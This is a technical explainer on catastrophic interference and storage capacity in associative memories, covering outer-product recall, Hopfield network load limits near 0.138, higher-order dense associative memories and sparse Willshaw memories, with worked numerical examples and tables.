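# Catastrophic interference in associative memories: how the number and correlation of stored patterns drive forgetting

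## What an associative memory stores and how it can fail

An associative memory returns a stored item when given part of that item or another item stored with it. A conventional computer memory instead keeps each item at a numbered address, and a program needs that number to retrieve the item. In neural-network versions of associative memory, all items share one set of connection weights, so storing a new item changes weights that are needed to recall older ones. Catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, is an abrupt and large loss of earlier learning that follows when such a system stores or learns more.

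Research on how much a shared matrix of weights can hold goes back to *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969), which analysed a grid of on/off switches for sparse patterns, and *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982), which used densely active units that feed back on one another. Research on failures in sequential learning began in 1989, when McCloskey and Cohen taught a network one set of facts, then another, and found that it had lost the first set.

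### Recall by content

Hopfield's example is a memory that stores the full citation of a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. Given only Wannier's name and the year, the memory should produce the whole citation, and an ideal memory would do so even if the name were misspelled. The input fragment is called the cue, and recovering the whole pattern from it is called pattern completion. A memory built for this task is autoassociative, because each pattern serves as the key to itself.

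A heteroassociative memory stores pairs. A key, such as a face, retrieves a value, such as a name, and the two need not resemble each other. Pattern completion works in nearly the same way. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, treated it as the special case in which key and value are the same pattern, and demonstrated it on a simulated retina of 140 elements. Kohonen superimposed the traces of two binary pictures in 4,000 randomly connected memory elements, then presented incomplete pictures as cues. Each cue retrieved most of the picture it came from. Kohonen attributed the missing portions to the random network having only some of the possible connections.

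A pattern here is a list of the activities of N units. In a dense pattern, each unit is +1 or −1, usually with about as many of one as the other. In a sparse pattern, k units are 1 and the rest, which are most of them, are 0. The fraction of active units, f = k/N, is the pattern's coding level. A pattern of 1,000 units with 20 active has a coding level of 0.02.

Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, distinguished a local store, where each location contributes to only one message, from a distributed store, where one location may serve many, as when all the patterns share the same weights. Distributed stores can survive the loss of some locations and can work from slightly wrong cues, which local stores handle badly, but the record of one message can distort the record of another. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, made the same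 point about trained networks, arguing that the shared weights that let them generalise and tolerate damage also cause them to forget.

### The outer-product rule and its smallest case

The simplest way to store many pairs in one matrix is to add them up. For each pair, take every connection from a unit of the key to a unit of the value, multiply the activities at its two ends, and add the product to that connection's weight. This is the outer-product rule. Its other name is the Hebbian rule, after Donald Hebb's proposal that a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active together. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the keys and v₁, v₂ and so on their values, the weight matrix is

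W = v₁q₁ᵀ + v₂q₂ᵀ + …

with one term for each of the M stored pairs. To recall a value, multiply the matrix by a key. With q₁ as the cue, the output is

Wq₁ = (q₁·q₁)v₁ + (q₂·q₁)v₂ + (q₃·q₁)v₃ + …

where the dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching components. The wanted value appears in the leading term. Every other stored value appears too, in proportion to how much its key resembles the cue.

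Two pairs are enough to see the effect. Let both keys have length 1, let their inner product be c, and let the two values be orthogonal, meaning that their inner product is 0. Then the output for q₁ is

Wq₁ = v₁ + c·v₂

If c = 0, the output is exactly v₁, and the second pair has no effect. Kohonen showed that this holds for any number of pairs as long as all the keys are orthogonal and of equal length. If c = 0.5, the output is v₁ + 0.5v₂. For example, if q₁ = (1, 0), q₂ = (0.5, 0.866), v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), the matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866), and the cue q₁ produces (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0).

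The unwanted term c·v₂ is crosstalk, the part of a recalled signal that comes from stored patterns other than the one sought. Kohonen used the word for the effect of non-orthogonal keys and noted that crosstalk can be positive or negative. For example, if c were −0.5, half of v₂ would be subtracted from the recalled signal.

Whether crosstalk of this size does any harm depends on how the network processes its output. A purely linear memory leaves the crosstalk in. In Hopfield's example, a cue made of 0.6 of one stimulus and 0.4 of another makes a linear network produce the same meaningless blend of the two outputs. Hopfield's own network applies a threshold to each unit's summed input, so instead of blending the outputs it usually settles on the one that belongs to the stronger stimulus. A threshold can remove a moderate amount of crosstalk completely, but past some level it starts to make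 errors persist.

A few similar keys can interfere with recall as much as many nearly unrelated ones. Suppose the memory holds M pairs with orthogonal values of length 1, and every key except the wanted one has inner product c with the cue. The crosstalk then has squared length (M − 1)c², while the wanted value has squared length 1. The two are equal with four other keys at c = 0.5, or with a hundred at c = 0.1.

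Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this division to analyze the same additive memory in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory*. One part of the interference grows with the number of stored items and shrinks as the memory gets larger. The other part is the sum of the squared similarities between keys, and making the memory larger does not remove it. They measure the match between the recalled and true values as the cosine of the angle between them. For the two-key example at c = 0.5, their formula gives a cosine of 1/√1.25, or about 0.89.

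They also showed that the values matter once they are correlated. If v₂ equaled v₁, the output would be 1.5v₁, and the crosstalk would do no harm.

### Overlap and load

The number c in the example is an overlap, the normalised inner product of two patterns. It is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. For two dense patterns, the overlap is the product of their activities at each unit, averaged over the N units. An overlap of 0.5 means the patterns agree on three quarters of their units. For two sparse patterns with k active units each, the overlap is the number of active units they share, divided by k.

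Unrelated random patterns are orthogonal only on average. Two random dense patterns of 1,000 units typically have an overlap of about 0.03, positive or negative, because chance overlaps are on the order of 1/√N. Two random sparse patterns share some active units by chance, and their average overlap equals the coding level f, which is close to 0 when few units are active. Kohonen remarked that patterns with many zeros are usually close enough to orthogonal for this reason.

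These small accidental overlaps explain why a memory can fail from the number of stored patterns alone. Each overlap contributes about 1/N to the squared crosstalk, so M patterns contribute about M/N. This ratio of stored patterns to units is called the load. In a dense memory of 1,000 units with 100 random patterns, the load is 0.1 and the typical crosstalk on each unit is about 0.3, compared with a signal of 1. Kropff and Treves (2007), in *Uninformative memories will prevail*, divided by the number of connections each unit receives rather than by the number of units. The two measures are nearly equal when every unit connects to every other.

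### What counts as successful recall

Capacity is the largest number of patterns that a memory can recall, and the figure means little without a statement of how good the recall must be. Three criteria are common for dense memories:

- **One given pattern exact.** Pick any stored pattern. With probability close to 1, all N of its units come back correct, though some other stored patterns may fail.
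- **All patterns exact.** With probability close to 1, every unit of every one of the M patterns comes back correct.
- **A small share of wrong bits.** The recalled pattern may differ from the stored one in a small fraction of its units.

An associative memory can get almost every bit right and still often fail to recall a whole pattern exactly. For 10 random patterns in 100 units, Hopfield estimated that crosstalk would flip any particular bit with a probability of 0.0091. The memory therefore does well if a small share of wrong bits is acceptable, but the chance that a given pattern has no wrong bits is only about 0.4 (Hopfield's simulation gave 0.6). Using the calculated figure, the chance that all ten patterns were exact would be about 1 in 10,000 if they failed independently.

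The gap persists in large networks. *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories* (Gritsenko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2017) collects the limiting formulas for the Hopfield network. For 1,000 units, they give a capacity of about 72 patterns if one given pattern must be recalled exactly, 36 if all patterns must be, and 140 if a few wrong bits are allowed. The exact-recall limits come from the analysis in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (McEliece and colleagues, 1987). Some papers use a different test. For example, *Storage Capacity in Associative Networks for (Near) Perfect Recall* (Kleinfeld, 2005) allows at most one wrong bit in the whole memory, which is close to requiring exact recall of all patterns.

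Memories that hold key–value pairs can pass an easier test. If the possible values form a known list, the output only has to match the right value better than any other on the list. The two-key example passes at c = 0.5, with a score of 1 for v₁ against 0.5 for v₂. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that for random keys and values, the best possible N × N matrix passes this test for all M pairs until M ln M reaches N²/2. The limit on M therefore grows almost as fast as N², while the exact-recall limits of the Hopfield network grow slightly more slowly than N. Two published capacities can be compared safely only when they use the same task and criterion.

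### Overload and overwriting

A memory can lose old patterns after it takes in new ones for two quite different reasons.

Overload is a failure of recall that occurs because too many patterns share the weights. Hopfield stored 500 random patterns in a network of 100 units and found that none was stable. When the network started in a stored pattern, it moved away from it. The outer-product rule sums the patterns' contributions to the weights, so the order of storage made no difference, and the last pattern stored was no easier to recall than the first.

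The new patterns had not erased anything either. Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) stress in *TANSAR* that each association in such a memory is a separate additive term, so adding a pair leaves the other terms unchanged and subtracting a pair removes it exactly. If Hopfield had subtracted 495 of the 500 patterns, the matrix would have been the same as if he had stored only the other five, and five random patterns in 100 units are almost always stable.

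Overwriting is the loss of an older pattern because later learning changed the weights that held it. It requires a learning rule whose updates depend on the current weights, as the rules for training modern networks do. The two-key memory can also show overwriting. When it stores only the first pair, q₁ returns v₁ exactly. Presenting q₂ then returns c·v₁ instead of the target v₂, an error of v₂ − c·v₁. Adding the outer product of this error with q₂ to the matrix corrects the error in one step. The cue q₂ now returns v₂ exactly, but q₁ returns (1 − c²)v₁ + c·v₂. The first pair is therefore unchanged if c = 0, but at c = 0.5, q₁ returns 0.75v₁ + 0.5v₂.

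| How the matrix came about | Output for q₁ | Output for q₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Outer-product rule, both pairs | v₁ + 0.5v₂ | v₂ + 0.5v₁ |
| First pair stored, then errors on the second corrected | 0.75v₁ + 0.5v₂ | v₂ |
| Matrix chosen to fit both pairs together | v₁ | v₂ |

As the last row shows, a matrix with rows (1, −0.577) and (0, 1.155) returns both values perfectly, so the weights could have stored both pairs. Recall of the older pair got worse because the correction used only the newer one. McCloskey and Cohen's network is the standard larger-scale example. French recounts that after 15 trials on a new set of addition facts, the network could not answer any of the old ones.

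The literature uses "catastrophic" for both overwriting and overload. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applies the word to overwriting, in which deep networks lose earlier skills when they train on something new. *Content Addressable Memory Without Catastrophic Forgetting by Heteroassociation with a Fixed Scaffold* (2022) uses it in its title and studies Hopfield-like memories, where the danger is overload. The two failures can look the same from outside because in both an old pattern disappears after new ones arrive. Testing the newest pattern usually helps to tell them apart. An overloaded outer-product memory recalls it no better than the rest, while a system that has overwritten older patterns typically recalls it best.

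## How the number of stored patterns limits a dense memory

A dense memory fails when the combined crosstalk from the other stored patterns becomes comparable to the signal from the pattern being recalled. For random patterns, a short calculation estimates how many patterns cause this, but explaining why recall then fails suddenly requires a longer calculation.

### Signal and crosstalk at one unit

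A Hopfield network of N units stores M random patterns using the outer-product rule. Each unit's value in a pattern is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every weight is divided by N to keep the numbers small, and no unit connects to itself. When the network is in one of the stored patterns, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the total. The unit keeps its stored value only if the total has the same sign as that value.

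Multiply the total by the unit's correct value, so that a positive result means the unit stays as it is. The sought pattern contributes (N − 1)/N, which is almost exactly 1. Each of the other M − 1 patterns contributes N − 1 terms that are +1/N or −1/N at random. Every term has variance 1/N², so the crosstalk has mean 0 and variance of about (M − 1)/N. Because it is the sum of many small independent terms, it follows a bell curve closely. The unit flips when the crosstalk is below −1, which happens with probability

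P = Φ(−√(N/(M − 1)))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. An exercise sheet from EPFL, the Swiss university, asks students to derive the same formula.

For N = 1,000 and M = 72, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.27, so the signal is 3.75 standard deviations from the point of failure. The flip probability is 0.0087%, which gives an expected 0.09 wrong bits per pattern, and about 92% of the patterns are stable at every unit. Raising M to 138, slightly less than double, increases the standard deviation to 0.37 and leaves the signal only 2.7 standard deviations from failure. The flip probability is then 40 times as high, at about 0.35%, or three to four wrong bits per pattern. (At a load of exactly 0.14, the flip probability is 0.38%, which rounds to the 0.4% often quoted.)

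The formula also explains the exact-recall limits proved in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory*. The tail of the bell curve shrinks roughly as e^(−N/2M), and any of a pattern's N units could be wrong, so the expected number of errors per pattern is roughly N·e^(−N/2M). This stays below 1 while M is below N/(2 ln N), which gives the 72 patterns mentioned earlier for 1,000 units. Requiring every pattern to be exact raises the number of bits at risk from N to MN. Since ln(MN) is nearly 2 ln N, the limit halves to N/(4 ln N).

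As the network grows, the limit for exact recall therefore falls as a fraction of N, the number of units. For one given pattern to be recalled exactly, the number of stored patterns can be at most 7.2% of N at a thousand units and 3.6% at a million. If a fixed share of wrong bits is acceptable, the limit is a fixed fraction of N.

### Why recall collapses instead of fading

P measures the error in only the first update from a perfect starting state. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) treats this error as a lower bound, because wrong bits make further wrong bits more likely. P rises smoothly with M, so the formula doesn't predict a sudden failure, but a network with only 0.35% of its bits wrong after one update may not have room for many more patterns.

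A wrong bit makes further errors more likely in two ways. It weakens the signal, which equals the overlap m between the network's state and the pattern being retrieved. If 1% of the units are wrong, m drops from 1 to 0.98. The wrong bit also strengthens the crosstalk from the other stored patterns, and this effect is larger. A unit flips because those patterns pushed it, so the flip moves the network's state slightly toward them, and they then push harder on all the other units.

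Lecture notes from MIT calculate the size of this feedback. Suppose the state has a small accidental overlap with an unwanted pattern. That overlap flips some units that were close to their threshold, which adds a further overlap C times as large. This flips more units and adds C² times the original overlap, and so on. The total overlap is 1 + C + C² + … = 1/(1 − C) times the original, so the variance of the crosstalk rises from M/N to r·M/N, where r = 1/(1 − C)². C depends on how many units are close to their threshold, and stronger crosstalk brings more units close to it.

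The network settles where these quantities agree with one another. With α for the load M/N, the conditions reduce to one equation:

α = ½ [erf(x)/x − (2/√π)·e^(−x²)]²

Here x is the signal divided by √2 times the standard deviation of the crosstalk, and erf is the error function, erf(x) = 2Φ(x√2) − 1. Solving for x gives the final overlap, m = erf(x), and therefore the share of units that are wrong once the network has stopped changing. The right-hand side has a maximum of 0.138, so at higher loads the equation has no solution and the network has no resting state near the stored pattern.

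Solving the equation at several loads shows how differently the two errors behave:

| Load M/N | One-step error | Crosstalk multiplier r | Error after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08% | 1.04 | 0.10% |
| 0.13 | 0.28% | 1.21 | 0.64% |
| 0.1379 | 0.35% | 1.49 | 1.6% |
| 0.14 | 0.38% | no solution | recall fails |

At a load of 0.10, the feedback has little effect. Just below the limit, it increases the crosstalk variance by half and the error more than fourfold. The one-step error barely changes as the load crosses the limit, which is why Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, calls the simple signal-to-noise calculation indispensable but says that it does not by itself yield the limit of 0.138.

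In *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks* (1985), Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky found the limit using methods from the physics of disordered magnets. They showed that below a load of about 0.14, the network has two stable states for each stored pattern: one almost identical to the pattern, and that same state with every sign reversed. Their longer account, *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks Near Saturation* (1987), reports that the error in these states is under 1.5% and that the states disappear discontinuously at the limit. In simulations above the limit, the network's final state still had some overlap with the stored pattern but contained too many errors to be useful.

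In a large network, storing a few patterns too many overloads the memory and makes all of them unrecoverable. A network whose weights decay over time would keep the recent ones. Recall fails more gradually in small networks. In Dehghani's simulations of these, which started from cues with 10% of their bits flipped, the transition was also shifted, and its position depended on whether recall was measured by average overlap or by the share of trials ending with an overlap above 0.9.

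At light loads the same dynamics repair errors. Dehghani stored 18 patterns in 400 units and started the network from one of them with 28% of its bits flipped, which gave an initial overlap of 0.44. The network recovered the pattern completely. It could do so because, in the one-unit calculation, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of only 0.21, compared with a signal of 0.44. Updating every unit once from the damaged cue would therefore leave about 1.6% of them wrong and bring the signal back to 0.97 for the next round.

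### Stored patterns and the deepest energy minima

Hopfield's network has an energy, a number that no single-unit update can increase. Apart from a constant, it is

E = −(N/2)(m₁² + m₂² + …)

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the overlaps of the current state with each stored pattern. The network moves downhill until it reaches a local minimum, a state in which no single flip lowers the energy any further. Ideally these minima would be the stored patterns and nothing else.

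The formula also gives low energy to states that partly match several patterns. In Dehghani's example, each unit takes the majority value among three stored patterns. The resulting state has an overlap of ½ with each pattern and an energy of about −3N/8, compared with −N/2 for a stored pattern. This minimum is shallower, but it can still trap the network. At higher loads, the network also has minima called spin-glass states, which resemble no stored pattern in particular.

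According to Amit and colleagues, the states that correspond to stored patterns are the deepest energy minima only below a load of about 0.05, or 50 patterns in 1,000 units. Between 0.05 and 0.138 they are still stable, but spin-glass states have lower energy. Recall works in this range because the network starts near the target pattern and stops at the first minimum it reaches. A search for the lowest energy overall would return a spin-glass state instead of a stored pattern. Amit and colleagues also found a problem at loads below 0.03, where mixture states appear.

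### How much of the limit has been proved

The figure of 0.138 comes from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually reliable but is not a proof. For independent random patterns, the simplest version of the method gives 0.137906, and two successive refinements give 0.138186 and 0.138187, according to results collected in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (Stojnic, 2026). Refining the approximation therefore barely changes the figure.

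Proved values are lower. Feng, Shcherbina and Tirozzi (2000), in *On the Critical Capacity of the Hopfield Model*, showed that a large network has a stable state of the required kind up to a load of 0.113. Other proofs use a stricter definition of storage, which requires a barrier of higher-energy states around the pattern. Under that definition, Stojnic lists successive proved loads of 0.056, 0.071 and 0.08.

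The two sets of bounds differ partly because they use different definitions of capacity. Stojnic (2024), in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*, applied one method to both definitions and obtained 0.1382 without the barrier and 0.1298 with it. The barrier therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap between 0.08 and 0.138. Most of the gap comes from the difficulty of the proofs. Each proved figure is a lower bound on capacity, so all of them are consistent with the higher estimate.

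### Raising the limit with higher-order interactions

In Hopfield's network, each stored pattern influences the next state of every unit in proportion to its overlap with the current state. The sought pattern has an overlap of 1, while each unrelated pattern has an overlap of about 1/√N, where N is the number of units. As more patterns are stored, the weak influences of the unrelated ones eventually add up and interfere with recall.

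Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, weakened those votes by changing the energy. Hopfield's energy sums the squares of the overlaps. Theirs can sum the nth powers instead, where n is the order of the interaction, and the strength of each vote is then approximately the overlap to the power n − 1. The sought pattern still votes with strength 1. In a network of 1,000 units, a typical unrelated pattern votes with a strength of 0.03 at order 2, 0.001 at order 3 and 0.00003 at order 4. (The name "dense associative memory" refers to how many patterns fit, and is separate from the use of "dense" for patterns of +1s and −1s.)

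The signal-to-noise calculation carries over. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, work it through for a general energy function. When the signal is scaled to 1, the crosstalk variance at order n is

(2n − 3)!!·M/N^(n−1)

where the double factorial multiplies the odd numbers up to 2n − 3, giving 1, 3 and 15 for orders 2, 3 and 4. Holding the variance fixed allows M to grow as N^(n−1). Exact recall of one given pattern again costs a logarithm, and Krotov and Hopfield give its limit as N^(n−1)/(2(2n − 3)!! ln N). For 1,000 units the formulas give:

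| Order n | Patterns, one given pattern exact | Patterns, one-step error of about 0.35% | Distinct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 138 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 24,000 | 46,000 | 166 million |
| 4 | 4.8 million | 9.2 million | 41 billion |

The figures for small errors consider only the first update. Krotov and Hopfield described the 0.5% error they allowed as arbitrary, so the power of N is more informative than its coefficient. In *On a Model of Associative Memory with Huge Storage Capacity*, Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017) proved the exact-recall limit, with the same constant, for a closely related network. They cite an earlier proof for the case with small errors.

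A small example from Krotov and Hopfield shows what the extra order adds. Three units store four patterns: (−1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). In each, the third unit is the "exclusive or" of the other two. Under the outer-product rule, the four contributions to each pairwise weight cancel to 0, so the network stores nothing. But the product of all three activities is −1 in every pattern, and these contributions add up to −4. At order 3 the network can therefore recover the third unit from the other two, even though it holds more patterns than it has units.

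Demircigil and colleagues also studied replacing the power with an exponential function. They proved that the network can then store e^(αN) random patterns, all exactly stable, for any α below (ln 2)/2. The number of stored patterns can therefore approach 2^(N/2), which is the square root of the number of possible patterns and roughly the number at which two random patterns start to coincide by chance.

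The exponential network can also repair damaged cues, but if it must correct a random 10% of the bits, the theorem guarantees storage only for α below 0.184 instead of 0.347. For 100 units, this would lower the number of patterns from about 10¹⁵ to about 10⁸, although the theorem strictly applies only to very large networks.

These results assume independent, unbiased patterns, but the gain extends to biased and sparse patterns. *Dense Associative Memory with biased patterns* (2026) finds the same growth with N when the patterns share a bias b toward one sign, with the load rescaled by (1 − b²)^n. For sparse patterns, *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) gives N^n/(log N)^n as the natural scale for the number of stored patterns.

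### What the extra capacity costs

A weight in an order-3 memory joins three units instead of two, and a network of N units has about N³/6 such triples. The number of weights grows as fast as the information they hold. At the loads in the table's small-error column, the network stores about 0.28 bits per distinct weight at order 2, 0.28 at order 3 and 0.22 at order 4. Higher orders store far more patterns per unit, but no more information per weight. Connections among three or more units are also hard to build in hardware or biological tissue.

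The alternative is to keep the patterns themselves and compute each one's overlap with the current state during recall. The exponential network in effect has to work this way, since its energy expands into interactions of every order. Storage then requires MN numbers, and at 10¹⁵ patterns of 100 bits the list alone would take 12.5 petabytes. A later design by Krotov and Hopfield, which Dehghani describes, needs only ordinary pairwise connections but adds a second group of units to represent the memories. The simplest form has one such unit for each pattern, which comes close to what Willshaw called a local store. Each new pattern brings its own weights, so the patterns no longer share a weight matrix and interfere only when the network compares them with a cue.

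Some newer designs try to avoid needing a hidden unit for every pattern. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a network whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Its stored patterns cannot all be arbitrary, because a modest number of pairwise weights of limited precision cannot specify exponentially many independently chosen patterns. Dehghani similarly warns against treating a count of stable states as a count of stored data.

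## Sparse binary memories and how they fill up

Higher-order interactions let a memory store more patterns by adding weights. Sparse patterns achieve a similar gain with ordinary pairwise connections that need only one bit each. Willshaw and colleagues proposed a memory of this kind as an improvement on the hologram, then a popular model of associative memory. Sommer and Palm, in *Bidirectional Retrieval from Associative Memory*, trace an older, related design to Steinbuch's "Lernmatrix" of the early 1960s, but today this kind of memory is usually called the Willshaw memory.

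### Storing and recalling a pattern

All weights start at 0. To store a pattern, the memory sets to 1 every weight between two units that are both active in it. Once a weight is 1, it never changes, however many patterns use it. Each unit also has a weight to itself that follows the same rule. Gripon, Heusel and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories*, kept these self-connections because their simulations worked better with them.

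At recall, the cue switches on some units. Every unit in the network then adds up its weights from those units, which counts how many of them it has shared a stored pattern with. A unit becomes active if its count reaches a threshold, normally the number of active units in the cue. If the cue is an intact pattern of k units, a unit must therefore be connected to all k of them.

For example, suppose each pattern has two active units, and the memory stores {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Given the cue {1, 2}, units 1 and 2 each count 2 and become active, while unit 3 counts only 1 and stays off. Storing {2, 3} adds a connection between units 2 and 3, so unit 3 is now connected to both cue units. Its count rises to 2, and the output is {1, 2, 3} instead of {1, 2}, even though the weights of the first pattern have not changed.

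With an intact cue, the output can contain extra active units, called false units here, but it can never miss a true one. Storing the pattern set all k of the weights that each of its units needs, and storing later patterns removed none of them, so those units always reach the threshold. The same holds if the cue lacks some of the pattern's units, as long as the threshold is lowered to the number that remain. True units can be missed only when the cue contains active units that do not belong to the pattern. If such a unit is included in the threshold count, a true unit with no connection to it falls one short.

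Like the outer-product memory, a Willshaw memory therefore fails by overload rather than overwriting. If storage never stops, every weight eventually becomes 1 and all the memories are lost, as Barrett and van Rossum (2008) note in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*. Preventing this requires a rule that also switches weights off.

### The fill fraction and the number of false units

If each unit is active with probability f, a random pattern activates both members of a given pair with probability f². The chance that none of M patterns does so is (1 − f²)^M. The share of weights equal to 1, the fill fraction, is therefore

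p = 1 − (1 − f²)^M

which is close to 1 − e^(−Mf²) when f is small.

A false unit needs k weights that are all 1, even though the sought pattern set none of them. If each is 1 with probability p, independently of the others, the chance is p^k. There are N − k candidates, so the expected number of false units is

(N − k)·p^k

Take 1,000 units with exactly 10 active in each pattern. Each pattern then sets 45 of the 499,500 possible pairs, so the exact probability for a pair is 90/999,000, or about 0.00009. (The rounder value f² = 0.0001 would more than double the predicted errors at 5,000 patterns, because the tenth power magnifies small differences in p.)

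| Patterns stored | Fill fraction p | False units per recall, simple formula | False units per recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 7,700 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

Errors rise steeply once the memory is about half full. At 20,000 patterns, the simple formula gives more than 160 false units, and the ten true ones can't be told apart from them.

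The last column corrects for the independence assumption, which is not quite true. A unit that appears in many patterns has more of its weights set than usual, so the k weights it needs tend to be 1 together. With 5,000 patterns, the average unit has been active 50 times, but some have been active 65 times or more, and these cause a disproportionate share of the errors. The corrected figures average over the number of patterns in which the false unit was active, as Gripon and colleagues do in a proof. According to Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, the correlations are negligible when f is far below 1/√N. Here f is 0.01 and 1/√N is 0.03, so the simple formula is only a fair approximation.

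The bell curve that worked for dense memories is less reliable here because a false unit has to reach the extreme end of its range, all k weights out of k, where the curve fits poorly. At 5,000 patterns, it predicts only about a third as many false units as p^k does. Dubreuil and colleagues likewise found that it overestimates the capacity of sparse networks.

The same 1,000 units can hold 36 times as many sparse patterns (5,000) as dense ones (about 138), but each sparse pattern carries less information. A random dense pattern carries 1,000 bits, while a sparse one carries about 78, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 10 units from 1,000. The sparse memory therefore holds only 2.8 times as much information in total (389,000 bits against 138,000). Errors also matter more in a sparse pattern, because three false units make a pattern of 10 units 30% larger, whereas three wrong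 units out of 1,000 barely change a dense pattern. Willshaw described the messages that suit this kind of memory as highly redundant, meaning that they carry far less information than their length would allow.

One clear advantage of the sparse memory is that each weight takes only two values, while each weight in a dense memory of 138 patterns can take any of 139.

### How sparse the patterns should be

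Reducing the number of active units, k, has two opposite effects on capacity. Each pattern sets fewer weights, so the memory fills more slowly. But a false unit can also reach the threshold with fewer set weights, so storage must stop at a lower fill fraction.

To keep the expected number of false units at about 1, N·p^k must be about 1, which gives

k = ln N / ln(1/p)

For any fixed fill fraction, k should therefore grow as the logarithm of N. At p = 0.5 it is log₂ N, or 10 for a network of 1,000 units, which is why the example uses that number. The fill formula, with f = k/N, then gives the number of patterns:

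M = ln(1/(1 − p))·(N/k)²

Since k grows as log N, M grows as (N/log N)². If k grew in proportion to N, f would stay constant and a larger network would hold hardly any more patterns. If k stayed constant, the permitted fill fraction would shrink as N grew, and more and more of the weights would go unused.

For 1,000 units, the simple formula gives these figures when recall produces one false unit on average:

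| Active units k | Fill fraction p | Patterns | Bits per pattern | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 17,600 | 27 | 480,000 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 7,700 | 78 | 600,000 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1,800 | 191 | 350,000 |

The memory holds the most patterns when they are extremely sparse, but the most information at around k = 10. The figure for k = 30 is optimistic, because f is then close to 1/√N and busy units cause many more errors. Knoblauch and Sommer (2016) likewise write in *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* that the Willshaw memory in general is optimal only for very small groups of active units, with k near log N.

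Gripon and colleagues proved the scaling without assuming independence. They considered patterns with ln N active units on average. In a large network, a given pattern is almost certain to be stable if M is below 0.459·(N/ln N)² and almost certain to be unstable if M is above it. The simple formulas give the same constant, −ln(1 − 1/e), because setting k = ln N requires p = 1/e, which can then be substituted into the fill formula. Busy units therefore raise the error rate in a network of 1,000 units but do not change the limit for very large ones.

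### Where 0.69 bits per weight comes from

In a large network, a pattern of k active units carries about k·log₂ N bits. Multiplying by M and dividing by the N² weights gives ln(1/(1 − p))·log₂ N/k. Substituting the formula for k leaves

information per weight = ln(1 − p)·ln(p)/ln 2

The expression is symmetrical in p and 1 − p and reaches its maximum at p = 0.5, where it equals ln 2, or 0.69 bits. Half the weights are then 0 and half are 1, which makes them as unpredictable as they can be. Dubreuil and colleagues derive the same formula and note that the memory keeps more than half of its maximum capacity for any fill fraction between 0.1 and 0.9.

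The figure of 0.69 bits per weight needs care when each pattern is its own key. The weight from unit 3 to unit 7 then always equals the weight from 7 to 3, so only about half of the N² weights are distinct. Counting those alone would give 1.39 bits per weight, more than a one-bit weight can hold. This impossible figure arises because the calculation tests whether a complete pattern stays unchanged, and a complete cue already contains all the information that recall returns. A fairer measure counts only what recall adds to the cue. Sommer and Palm give (ln 2)/4, or 0.17 bits per weight, for completing a partial pattern, and (ln 2)/2, or 0.35 bits, for retrieving a different pattern from a noisy key. The full 0.69 bits does measure retrieved information when an intact key retrieves a separate value, because all N² weights are then distinct.

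These figures include the weights that are still 0. Knoblauch and Sommer point out that a network could prune them after learning. If few weights are set, each remaining connection can then store well over 1 bit, because its location also carries information.

### Stricter criteria and damaged cues

The 0.69 figure applies when only one given pattern must be stable. Dubreuil and colleagues report that if every stored pattern must be stable, and all have the same number of active units, capacity falls to (ln 2)/3, or 0.23 bits per weight.

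The factor of three comes from the number of units that could be wrong, which is about N for one pattern but MN for all patterns. Because M grows almost as fast as N², ln(MN) is close to 3 ln N in a very large network. At the same fill fraction, k must therefore be three times as large, which reduces the number of patterns by a factor of nine. Each pattern contains three times as much information, so the total information falls by a factor of three. (In a dense memory, the same change of criterion only halves the capacity.) If the example network keeps 10 active units per pattern, the simple formula gives a limit of about 2,850 patterns for one expected false unit across the whole memory, compared with 7,700 for one per recall.

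Incomplete cues reduce capacity even more. If a cue contains only 5 of a pattern's 10 units, the threshold drops to 5, and the chance that an unrelated unit reaches it rises from p^10 to p^5. With 5,000 patterns stored, the expected number of false units rises from 0.04 to about 6. For large networks, Gripon and colleagues proved that deleting half of the active units from the cue lowers the constant in the capacity limit from 0.459 to 0.145, a loss of about two thirds. A Willshaw memory can tolerate damaged cues only if it stores far fewer patterns than the maximum. Dubreuil and colleagues note that at maximum capacity, it tolerates no damage to any pattern's cue.

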